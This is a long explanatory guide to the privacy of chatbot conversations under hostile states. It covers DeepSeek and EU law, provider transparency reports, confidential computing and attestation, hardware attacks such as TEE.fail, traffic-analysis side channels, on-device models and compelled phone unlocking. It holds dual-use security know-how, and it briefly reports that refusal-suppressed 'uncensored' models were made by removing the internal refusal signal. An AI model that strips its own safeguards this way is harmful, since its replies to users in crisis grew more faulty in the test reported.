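Berlin's regulator asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to bring its data flows to China into line with EU law or withdraw its apps from German stores. When the company did neither, the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but they did not remove it.

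Christakis shares the Berlin regulator's concern about access by the Chinese state but criticises its legal reasoning. The regulator relied on Chapter V of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the Union. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a transfer requires one organisation to pass data to another, so Chapter V does not apply when a company outside the EU collects data directly from a user. TikTok's case, described in the section on China, was different because the company was giving Chinese staff access to data it already held on European users.

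DeepSeek still has to meet the regulation's other requirements, including a legal basis, transparency and security. Christakis and Raj consider the Garante's reliance on the security requirement in Article 32 more precise. Their view seems right for data that goes directly from a user's phone to a Chinese server. But Berlin could reply that it referred to data going to "Chinese data processors". If DeepSeek passes conversations to a separate company, as it did with Volcano Engine, that second step might be a transfer.

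The user's chat is in China on either reading. The argument determines which order a European court would uphold, and it matters even less in countries where EU law gives users no rights. DeepSeek is also popular in those countries. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that puts its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. A Russian who chooses DeepSeek over Alice moves the log away from the FSB's equipment and into the reach of Chinese agencies, which may suit someone who mainly fears the Russian police.

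### Yandex, a companion app and a Gulf provider

Russian law largely determines where Yandex, the company behind Alice, must keep Russian users' data. An assessor should check whether Yandex's published figures on data requests list Alice separately, because a total that also covers email and taxis doesn't show how many requests involved conversations with the assistant. A promise in the privacy policy to share data only as the law requires is also weak protection, because the law requires Yandex to share so much. Yandex's fine for refusing to give the FSB access to its smart-home system is more informative than either document.

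With a companion app, the first question may have two answers, because another company may host the model and keep its own copy of the chats. An assessor should identify that company, and ask the question again if the app is sold, since terms like Nomi's let user content pass to the buyer. A small app may never have received a government demand. If so, even an honest statement that it has never disclosed a chat isn't evidence of how it would respond to its first demand.

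HUMAIN Chat, the Saudi assistant, stores its data in the kingdom. The company also advertises compliance with the Saudi data law, but this is less useful to an assessor because the company could comply fully and still hand over every chat to a security agency. The assessor should check the current privacy policy for retention periods, human review and notice to users. If the policy is vague on any of these, it is worth asking the company in writing, from an account that holds no intimate conversations.

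### Silence and reported zeros

When a privacy policy doesn't mention something, it is safest to assume that the company does whatever the law and its technology allow. A cautious user would assume that the company keeps chats indefinitely if the policy gives no retention period, and that some employees can read them if it doesn't mention human reviewers. These assumptions may be too pessimistic, but wrongly trusting the company could harm a user much more than the inconvenience of being too cautious.

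A company's silence about government demands is informative only if the company might have disclosed something had the facts been different. A Chinese provider that publishes no figures would probably publish none whether the state made ten demands a year or ten thousand, so its silence gives no reason to raise or lower an estimate based on the law and the company's record. If OpenAI stopped publishing its count of content requests after years of doing so, that would be more worrying, because something must have prompted the change.

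A reported zero is informative only if the company would have seen any demands, was free to publish them and counted them in that category. Anthropic reported zero content, non-content and emergency requests for the first half of 2025. These zeros are good evidence about ordinary requests in those six months, but they exclude secret orders, which Anthropic reports separately as a range.

Even if a provider accurately reports zero requests for one half-year, that is weak evidence about the next. If requests arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ per half-year, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ. At an average of three, that chance is still about 5%, so a single zero can't comfortably rule out any rate below three. The two content requests that Anthropic received from July to December 2025, the half-year after its zero, are consistent with a rate that low. But it also received 20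 non-content requests, so the rate of those had almost certainly risen.

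## Choosing an encrypted cloud chatbot

A provider's documents show which conversations it might hand over, and encryption can reduce what it is able to hand over. Encryption is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a messenger. When the woman from the earlier sections writes to her partner on Signal, the message goes to her partner's phone, and the company carrying it can't read it. With a cloud chatbot, the provider's server is the recipient. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 description of the company's own AI servers, acknowledges that a large model needs unencrypted access to the request, which rules out end-to-end encryption in the usual sense.

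Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting the server calculate with numbers it can't read. But it turns every number into a far larger encrypted object, and each calculation adds noise that the server must keep clearing so it doesn't ruin the result. A language model needs billions of calculations for each word. Proton's *Lumo security model*, which describes the Swiss company's chatbot, cites experiments in which a reply took more than a day, while ordinary chatbots answer in seconds. Even if the method became a thousand times faster, the woman would still wait nearly a minute and a half for each reply. Anthropic also judged in 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for this use. Every practical service therefore decrypts the message somewhere.

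### Four meanings of "encrypted"

In an advertisement, "encrypted" can refer to four protections. Encryption in transit protects the message on its way to the server. Storage encryption with the provider's keys protects the log on the provider's disks. Some services encrypt the log so that only the user's password or device can unlock it. Confidential computing protects the message while the model processes it.

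How much each one helps depends on what the authorities demand. They can order a provider to hand over data it already holds, but they can also order it to start recording data it would otherwise discard. In 2021 Swiss authorities made Proton log the IP address of a French climate activist who used its email service, although it did not normally keep such logs.

| Protection | What an order served today could obtain | What an order to record from now on could obtain |
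|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | The whole stored log | Every new message |
| Storage encrypted with the provider's keys | The whole stored log, which the provider decrypts first | Every new message |
| Storage that only the user can unlock | Account data, metadata and a log that is unreadable without the user's password or device | New messages, and the earlier part of any conversation the user continues |
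| Confidential computing, with no stored log or one that only the user can unlock | Account data and whatever metadata the provider keeps | More metadata, but no messages unless someone changes the software or breaks the hardware |

ChatGPT and Claude encrypt conversations in transit and in storage, but the company holds the storage keys. This protects the log from someone who taps the line or steals a disk, but not from a valid warrant, because the company can decrypt the log to comply. None of the four protections helps if an officer or a relative is holding the unlocked phone.

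### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing isolates part of a server so that even the server's operator can't read the data inside. Meta uses it for some AI features in WhatsApp and documents the process closely in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026. In simplified form, a request goes through these steps:

1. An AMD processor starts the software in an isolated area and encrypts that area's memory with keys that the rest of the server never sees. An NVIDIA graphics processor, which runs the model, joins after a similar check.
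2. The processor calculates a measurement of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. Meta has already published the measurements of its approved software in a log that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps. New entries can't replace old ones.
4. The user's phone sends a random number. The processor returns a signed statement that covers the measurement, the number and a new encryption key. This is remote attestation. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD, that nobody is replaying an old statement, and that the measurement is in the log.
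5. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts the message so that only the approved software can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The model replies, and the software discards the message. It has no database, so the phone must resend the conversation so far with each new message.

Other measures hide who is asking. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Meta. It also carries a credential showing that it comes from a genuine WhatsApp user, without identifying the user. Apple's version, which it calls "target diffusion", is meant to stop an intruder who takes over one server from steering a chosen person's requests to it.

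If an officer in Dubai persuaded Meta to answer a demand for the woman's conversations in this system, the company could give him her WhatsApp account details, but it would have no transcript.

### What each service protects

Apple, Meta, Google and the chatbot Confer use confidential computing or something close to it. Proton's chatbot, Lumo, relies on storage that only the user can unlock.

| Service | Where the model reads the message | What the provider stores | What the user's device can check |
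|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Hardened servers built on Apple's chips, and now some in Google's data centres | Nothing after the reply | That the server runs software listed in a public log |
| Meta Private Processing | Isolated AMD and NVIDIA hardware | Nothing after the session | That the server runs software listed in Cloudflare's log |
| Google Private AI Compute | Isolated AMD hardware and hardened Google chips | Nothing after the session | That Google's internal system has approved the server |
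| Confer | Isolated hardware | A history that only the user's device can unlock | Which software the server runs |
| Lumo | Proton's own model servers, without hardware isolation | A history that only the user's password can unlock | That it is encrypting to Proton's published key |

Users can't tell from a company's name which design a particular chat uses. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* lists two early uses of Google's system, both on Pixel phones: suggestions in Magic Cue and summaries in the Recorder app. But Google stores ordinary Gemini chats. Apple's system was built for Apple Intelligence, the AI features in its devices, and doesn't protect a chatbot app that someone installs on an iPhone.

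WhatsApp similarly protects only some chats with its AI assistant. *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta began introducing a private, temporary mode for the assistant on 13 May. This mode runs on Private Processing, but ordinary chats with the assistant don't get this protection. Meta can still see that someone opened an incognito chat, though not what they wrote, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

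Web search takes part of a conversation out of the protected area. When a question needs current information, Meta's model writes up to five search queries per message, each of at most 100 characters, and sends them in readable form through Meta's other servers to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but 100 characters is enough for the name of a clinic, a town and a diagnosis. Users can switch web search off, which is advisable when discussing a secret.

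Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal. It encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device generates and stores, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, and people with the necessary skills can check the code. Of the five services, it comes closest to a general chatbot that keeps a history its operator can't read. However, Confer is a small, new company that has had less outside scrutiny than Apple and has less money to fight a government.

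Proton cannot read the chat history Lumo stores, but new messages are less protected. Proton says its model server decrypts each one, processes it as readable text and keeps no log. IT Security Guru's *Proton launches Lumo 2.0, doubling down on zero-access encryption* (2026) therefore overstates the protection when it says that not even Proton can read what users type. *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a user's request on Proton's feedback forum, asks the company to close this gap. *Proton Lumo encryption*, an otherwise complimentary personal blog post, notes that Proton could in theory be forced to capture a particular user's new requests.

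Such an order would also expose earlier messages, because Lumo's server has no memory and the app sends the whole conversation again with every message. If the woman returned to a chat she began a year ago, the first captured message would contain the whole year's conversation. Starting a new chat for each subject would limit the damage. Lumo's fixed encryption key is another weakness. Someone inside Proton's network who saved the encrypted messages could read all of them if they later obtained the private key, whereas Meta's system creates a new key for each connection.

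Lumo still protects users much better than an ordinary chatbot does against a demand for old conversations, a stolen database or a curious employee on the storage team. A user who mainly fears a future order targeting her by name needs confidential computing or a model that runs on her own device.

### What attestation leaves unproved

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, emphasises that attestation shows which code a server loaded, but not that the code is correct. If the approved program contained a function that copied messages elsewhere, the phone would still receive a valid attestation and send the message.

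The approved program could itself be designed for surveillance. China's companion rules require providers to identify users in danger. A Chinese provider could run the necessary classifier inside an isolated server and send out only the alerts. It could then truthfully advertise confidential computing while compiling a list of users in crisis outside the server. Meta also runs classifiers inside its protected area, but says it designed the system so that even the size of the internal traffic doesn't reveal their results to the company.

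The protection therefore depends on outsiders reading the code. Apple promised to publish every production version of its software within 90 days of logging it. Meta makes its programs available to eligible researchers but can delay some for security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. It keeps its models and system prompts private. Because of these delays, a company under a secret order might run a recording function for weeks before outsiders could examine it. But the function would affect many users, and the log would preserve evidence of the change.

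Outsiders could verify less of Google's system at launch. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which servers had to pass an internal Google check against reference values, and the user's device trusted the result. Google published measurements of its programs and had an external auditor review the design, but it left outside inspection of the attestation evidence to later releases. An assessor should find out whether Google now allows that inspection.

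An audit is useful evidence about one version of a system. NCC Group (2025) examined several aspects of Meta's system, including attestation, hardware configuration and logging, but Meta has since changed the design. Apple's system has changed too. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, and that these servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview.

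Smaller services can use the same terms but offer much weaker guarantees. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar describes a security audit of one such "private inference" service. Its entry server built its code at startup, so the attestation did not cover a fixed program. An administrator might have been able to add a key for remote access without the attestation showing it. Debugging logs could also have exposed fragments of failed requests. Bednar still considers this more evidence than an ordinary service gives, which seems fair, but a user who read only the "private inference" label would expect much more.

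### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from isolated areas of a server. Both require someone to install a small device between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces them to a common weakness, which is that the processor always encrypts the same data in the same place to the same result. An observer who can't read the memory can still recognise repetitions, and TEE.fail uses these to work out secrets. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses refer to the same physical location. A full repair requires new hardware.

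The most valuable secret is the key that signs attestation statements. An attacker who had it could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, and the user's phone would then encrypt the message in a form the attacker could read. TEE.fail recovered such a key from Intel's technology.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone, with no physical access to the memory, to extract the root secret of AMD's Milan processors, a server generation from 2021. AMD derives the signing keys from that secret and the version of the processor's internal software. Someone who has the secret can therefore presumably produce a signature for any version, including one meant to fix the flaw.

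Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports the technology, argues that new vulnerabilities are added to the technology's record every year and that the infrastructure for checking attestations doesn't work at scale. The larger providers have responded by requiring more than one signature. Meta logs the identities of its authorised machines, so a key from some other AMD processor should not be enough to pass as one of them. Apple requires evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components in Google's data centres.

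To use these attacks on the woman, a state would have to compromise a server and get her messages sent to it. As an invented example, suppose it controls 10 of a provider's 10,000 servers and the system assigns sessions at random. Each session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a compromised server. Over 1,000 sessions, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Random assignment therefore protects a heavy user less than it seems to, but it does prevent the state from choosing whose conversations it receives. The state would get a conversation without a name or network address, and would have to identify the woman from what she had written.

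The location of the data centre also matters. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, and *AMD SEV-SNP* lists whoever hosts the machine among the parties that users must trust. Guards offer little protection if the government that wants the data can order them to let it in. Confidential computing in Oregon therefore protects a user in Abu Dhabi better than the same hardware in Abu Dhabi would. Relying on American chip makers is less of a risk against the governments considered here than against Washington, although Meta says its design does not address collusion by its hardware suppliers.

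### What encrypted traffic reveals

Isolated hardware doesn't change the pattern of traffic on the user's internet connection, so someone watching that connection may still be able to infer the subject of a conversation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Weiss and colleagues used such patterns to reconstruct 27% of chatbot replies and infer the topic of 53%.

In the Whisper Leak experiment from the first section, McDonald and Bar Or tested their classifiers on phrasings of the money-laundering question that had not appeared in training, so the method did not depend on memorising particular questions. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic. For eight of the 28 models, including DeepSeek's R1 on the company's own service, they projected that an observer could find half of all target conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation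 in 10,000 concerned the topic. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at once, nearly every conversation flagged would have been a false alarm.

Sending tokens in groups is one possible defence. In a test on an OpenAI model, groups of five lowered the classifier's score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but doubled or tripled the traffic. The score is a poor guide to what an observer could do with rare topics, so these small reductions, and the one from random padding, may matter more than they appear to. On two models where the classifier scored 91% and 93% without any added defence, an observer trying to find one in ten of the target conversations would have had to accept about 42 false alarms for each correct flag. Some risk remains, because an observer content to find one in twenty would have had no false alarms.

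McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined, and some never replied. DeepSeek was not among the four that had deployed a fix by that November. This matters to a Russian who chooses DeepSeek to keep conversations away from the FSB, because the agency can still watch Russian networks and DeepSeek's traffic was among the easiest to classify.

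To do this, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*, a security service would need a place to observe the traffic, a classifier trained for each provider, and a willingness to accept answers that are only probable. Russia already has the observation points, but the classifiers would need retraining as services change. The published experiments used single questions, however, and McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations, or several from the same person, to reveal more.

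*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) concludes that providers must disguise the whole pattern of packet sizes, timings and bursts. It found that rewording prompts reduced an observer's accuracy in identifying the model only from 93.2% to 69.5%. Users can choose a provider that has introduced a fix, or turn off word-by-word replies if the service allows it. McDonald and Bar Or also recommend a VPN, which hides the destination from the local network, but in the UAE using one to conceal a crime is a further offence.

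### Orders to change the software

Governments that can't break a product's security can try to make the company remove it. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way to unlock the phone. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, according to The Washington Post. In response, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain.

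Both cases show where the pressure would fall, although neither involved a chatbot. With confidential computing, the program on the user's phone performs the checks. Meta writes the WhatsApp app and Apple writes the iPhone's operating system, so either company could be ordered to release an update that skips the checks, without changing the servers. Where a service offers both an installed app and a website, the app is safer. An app update for everyone would be hard to hide from researchers. A website is easier to alter for one person, because the provider sends the program again at each visit and could include code that captures her password.

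American and British law allowed Apple to contest government demands for access to encrypted data. Russia imposes a duty to decrypt, and China's draft Cybercrime Law would impose a wider one. A provider with staff or servers in either country would therefore have little chance of keeping a design that makes compliance impossible.

### Blocked services and local replacements

China has used Apple's app store to control which services people can install. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017, more than a hundred AI apps in August 2023, and WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and Threads in April 2024, each time because of Chinese rules or official demands. Installed copies stay on people's phones but normally stop receiving updates. For WhatsApp, the missed updates include changes to the trusted keys and minimum hardware versions that Meta builds into the app for attestation.

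Russia more often blocks the service itself. It blocked Proton's email service in January 2020 and Signal in August 2024. In August 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp, and in November it threatened to block the app completely. Apple removed VPN apps from its Russian store in 2024 at the regulator's request. A Russian user should assume that any encrypted chatbot may stop working without notice, and should not keep the only copy of anything important there.

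Access is easier in the Gulf, but an app that works there may still lack its private mode, since companies often introduce such features country by country. The user needs to check that the mode is available on her own phone, with her own account, before she writes anything she would not want an ordinary chatbot to store.

A familiar product can also have a different operator in another country. Since 2018 a state-owned company in Guizhou has run Apple's iCloud service for customers in mainland China, and the encryption keys are stored there. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China. Apple's promises about Private Cloud Compute cover servers running software that Apple has approved and published. They would not cover a request that Alibaba answered on its own servers, where Chinese law would apply and Alibaba could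 presumably read the text.

The difference may not be visible on the screen. In 2025 Apple did not offer Apple Intelligence on iPhones bought in mainland China, even if their owners took them abroad. An iPhone bought elsewhere could use it if the account was also registered outside mainland China. Anyone assessing an iPhone should therefore ask where the owner bought it and where the account is registered, then check which company answers the request.

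## Running a chatbot on one's own device

An on-device model is a language model that runs on the user's own phone or computer. Once downloaded, it needs no server, so no provider holds a conversation log that police could demand or an insider could copy. It also keeps working if the government blocks foreign chatbots. But anyone holding the unlocked device can read whatever the app has saved, so seizure becomes the main risk.

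### What a local model leaves behind

Like other chat apps, a local one usually saves the chat history. *MindGap* (2026), a design for a support app for people with post-traumatic stress, keeps all patient information on the device, including stored sessions. If the phone backs up to the cloud, a copy may end up on a server. In mainland China, that server could belong to the state-owned company that runs Apple's iCloud. It is therefore safer to exclude the app from backups.

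A cloud keyboard sends what the user types to its vendor before the model receives it, and an assistant with permissions as wide as those proposed for Alice could read what other apps display. The download also leaves traces, since an app store ties it to an account and someone watching the connection can see several gigabytes arrive from a site that distributes models. These traces reveal that the woman from the earlier sections has a chatbot, but not what she has told it. A popular general-purpose model attracts less attention than one advertised for erotic role-play.

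### How much memory a model needs

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers usually train models at 16 bits per parameter and then compress them to fewer bits, which is called quantization. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are often bigger than this. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) gives the size of a good 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model as 18 GB, compared with 13.5 GB by the formula. The file is larger because such versions usually store some parts of the model with more than 4 bits per parameter.

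The conversation also takes up memory. UVA Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives figures for an older Google model with 4 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes 2.4 GB. A conversation of about 4,000 tokens (some 3,000 English words) adds 0.4 GB, one of 32,000 tokens 2.9 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens 11.6 GB. According to PrismML, an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use only about 6 GB for a model. The 32,000-token conversation would just fit, but a year of nightly chats would not, so the app would have to drop or summarize older messages.

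| Model | Memory for the model itself | Device that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.1 GB (phone version) | Phone with 6 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.5 GB (phone version) | Phone with 8 GB |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit version | 3.9 GB | iPhone 17 Pro, with 12 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.7 GB at 4 bits | Laptop with 16 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.5 GB at 4 bits | Computer with 32 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | About 20 GB | Apple computer with 32 GB |

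The Gemma sizes come from Google and the phone requirements from The Decoder. The device sizes for Gemma 4 12B and 31B are estimates that leave room for a conversation and other programs. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026 (葉, 2026, *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算*).

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle on recent high-end phones. Google's *Gemma 4* lists tests in which the E4B model produced 25 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and 22 on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, faster than most people read. Older and cheaper phones will be slower, and many have too little memory to run the model.

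### Supportive conversation

General rankings don't measure how good a small model is to confide in. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, for example, tests models small enough to run on a phone on knowledge, science, mathematics, following instructions and using software tools.

*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test. Writing in Chinese, a language model played people who were withdrawn, distrustful or volatile, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the results.

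| Model | Empathy | Adapting its approach | Improving mood | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (cloud) | 3.12 | 3.02 | 1.52 | 4.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (cloud) | 2.76 | 2.40 | 1.38 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4o (cloud, 2024) | 2.06 | 1.46 | 1.08 | 3.50 |
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 2.08 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (local) | 2.10 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 3.50 |
| The same 4B model after extra training | 2.80 | 2.62 | 1.42 | 4.00 |

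The ordinary small models did about as well as GPT-4o, which millions of people confided in, and clearly worse than the newer cloud models. None of them improved the simulated users' mood much. Extra training on 2,000 artificial dialogues brought the 4-billion-parameter model roughly level with Claude. That result probably overstates the model's ability, because half of those dialogues came from the same kind of simulated difficult user as the test.

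Larger open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, come closer to the performance of cloud models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that the best of them were equal to or slightly below closed models in emotional support. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), Gemma 4 models with their reasoning mode switched on matched or beat closed models at tracking a user's intentions and emotions. The largest open-weight models need a server, but the Gemma result is encouraging for anyone with a good laptop. Newer cloud models have come out since these tests, so the current gap may be wider.

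### Handling a crisis

Some small models are less dependable when someone mentions suicide. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on posts from people describing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which is small enough to run on a phone, failed to engage with 21 to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed to engage with 10 to 19%. Most of the other models almost always engaged, including Qwen3.5-9B, which fits on a laptop.

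Replies that engaged with the person could still be faulty. An AI judge checked each reply for 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving wrong information. On posts from a Reddit suicide forum, it found at least one fault in 55.5% of Llama's replies, 49.3% of Phi's and 39.4% of those from GPT-4o-mini, a small cloud model. Telling a model that the post expressed suicidal thoughts sometimes increased the share of faulty replies, in Llama's case to 71.8%.

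Instructions written with clinicians helped far more. They told the model to acknowledge what the person had said, ask about immediate safety and point to suitable human support. With both these instructions and the labels, the share of faulty replies on the Reddit posts fell to between 1.9% and 3.3% for all eight models. Goel and colleagues publish the instructions, and many local apps let users add standing instructions. The test used single posts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show that the replies would help a real person through a crisis.

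In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) found that every family of models they tested became worse at detecting suicidal statements as conversations grew longer, while eight clinicians held steady. They inserted statements, some of them suicidal, up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Larger and newer models did better, and most of the proprietary ones still outscored the clinicians at 200 turns. Repeating the instructions reversed most of the decline in the therapy transcripts. Someone using a small model should therefore start new chats often, which also saves memory and leaves less in any one chat for an officer to read.

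A model advertised for mental health is not necessarily a better choice. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) cites a test of 127 open-weight models in which tuning for mental health did not reliably improve the detection of suicidal thoughts. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) found that specialized models were worse than general ones at identifying crises.

Open-weight models are not necessarily unsafe. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports that 0.51% of replies from DeepSeek's open model were harmful, compared with 2.79% from the closed Grok 4 Fast, and concludes that safety training matters more than openness or size. But that DeepSeek model is far too large to run on a phone. Compressing a model to make it smaller can also remove some of its safe behaviour without lowering the quality of its answers, according to *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026).

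### Hybrid assistants

Some assistants answer easy requests on the device and send harder ones to a server. PrismML recommends such hybrids, with private tasks kept local and the hardest steps left to the cloud. But a long, complicated question about a family conflict is both private and hard, and the user may not know whether the software sent it to a server. Apple Intelligence is also a hybrid, although its servers have the protections described in the previous section.

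A user can check whether an app relies on a server by switching off mobile data and Wi-Fi and asking it a question. A difficult question is a better test, because a hybrid app may answer an easy one offline. If the app doesn't answer, it needs a server. If it does, it could still upload the conversation when the connection returns, so a cautious user would block its network access permanently, for instance with a firewall on a laptop, or keep it on a device that never goes online.

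### Where the model comes from

Many of the best small models are Chinese. Running one locally sends nothing to China, as Christakis confirms for DeepSeek. A model's name may not reveal its origin. Bonsai 27B, for example, is a compressed version of Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A chatbot run on one's own device can still give censored answers. The US standards institute NIST tested DeepSeek's models on its own machines and found that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for one version as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Since no company filter was applied in these tests, the censorship must be in the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

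The language a user writes in makes a large difference. On a later and larger set of questions, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this Chinese model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A user in Shanghai might often meet censorship that a user in Riyadh never notices. These tests covered politics and used models much too big for a phone, so they don't show how a small Chinese model responds to a woman who writes about her girlfriend. She can find out by first asking it about an invented person.

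Further training can remove the censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a modified DeepSeek model that discussed the detention of Uyghurs.

Anyone can alter an open model and upload the result, so a copy may be unsafe even if the original is safe. According to Christakis, the security firm Protect AI found nothing wrong with DeepSeek's official R1 files but found altered copies that could run any code they contained when a user loaded them. Such code could send her chats to a stranger. She should download from the developer's own page and avoid any model that needs permission to run remote code.

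Some altered copies of models are popular because they refuse nothing. Goel and colleagues tested the effect of removing refusals by suppressing the internal signal that causes them. On a set of Reddit posts that included every post Llama had refused to answer, the share of Llama's replies with at least one fault rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. An "uncensored" model may be more willing to write erotic fiction, but it is a worse choice for someone who may also talk to it about suicide.

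### Seizure and compelled unlocking

An unlocked phone exposes the local chatbot app's history and any cloud chatbots and messengers that are signed in. Encryption in transit doesn't prevent this. Legal powers to make someone unlock a phone differ by country.

- In China, Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law lets state security officers inspect a person's electronic devices with approval from the head of a city-level office. In criminal cases suspects must answer investigators' questions truthfully, although the same procedure law says that nobody may be forced to prove their own guilt.
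- Article 51 of Russia's constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, which gives a suspect grounds to withhold a passcode. But in 2018 the Constitutional Court held that investigators may examine a phone they have seized without a separate court order.
- The UAE's cybercrime law has no express power to demand a passcode, though a prosecutor might argue that refusing one conceals evidence under Article 18. Saudi prosecutors have wide powers to order searches, and a local lawyer should confirm how far these extend to passcodes.

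A right to refuse to unlock a phone gives little protection to someone alone with officers who can detain her. The Qatari officers described earlier reportedly forced people to unlock their phones. Officers can also hold a phone up to its owner's face or press her finger to the sensor, so it is safer to use a long passcode and turn off face and fingerprint unlocking. Switching the phone off before a checkpoint helps against forensic tools, because the main encryption keys are not in memory until she next enters the passcode.

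Encryption doesn't protect saved chats once the user gives in to pressure to unlock them, so on a local device it matters less than not keeping a chat history. An app that never saves chats is better than one that deletes them, since forensic tools can sometimes recover deleted data. If the app does save chats, automatic deletion should be on from the first day, because deleting them to impede an investigation is a crime in the UAE.

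The drawback is that the chatbot forgets her, which defeats much of the purpose of a companion. A short saved note could restore some continuity, but it carries the same risk as a cloud chatbot's saved memories.

### Secrecy and help in an emergency

When a chatbot runs on the user's own device, no company can detect that the user is in danger and alert an emergency contact or the police. A woman is safer without such alerts if her emergency contact is a brother who might harm her, or if her relationship is a crime and an alert would bring the police to her home. But a user whose family would help could die because no alert was sent.

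Help from the provider is also not guaranteed. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites a study of six leading chatbots, few of which consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. When a local model fails, however, no human is overseeing it who could notice.

A person who has had suicidal thoughts should therefore not make a small local model their only support, however dangerous their other secrets are. The woman can tell one trusted friend that she is sometimes at risk without explaining why, and discuss the details of her relationship only with a model that saves nothing. She should also look up a crisis line in advance and save the number on her phone, because an offline model can't check the number and may invent one. Calling the line leaves a record with the phone company, but it reveals far less about her than a chat log would.

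## Worked assessments of four users

Two people with the same secret and the same app may need opposite advice if one fears her brother and the other fears the police. An assessor therefore needs a threat model for each user, which is a structured account of what she wants to protect, from whom, how they could reach it, and what she would have to give up to protect it. Existing methods and analyses supply parts of such a model.

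### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's six questions

EFF's *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, takes the reader through six questions, which come down to these:

1. Which information needs protecting?
2. Who might try to get it?
3. How much harm would follow if they did?
4. How likely are they to try?
5. How much effort and inconvenience is protection worth?
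6. Which allies can help?

The guide is most useful for separating what could happen from what probably will. Its example is a phone company, which has access to all of a customer's data but is unlikely to post it online to harm her reputation. A customer can judge that likelihood because she knows roughly what a phone company wants, but she can't judge in the same way how often a security service searches chatbot logs. The guide has no rule for evidence that a state keeps secret.

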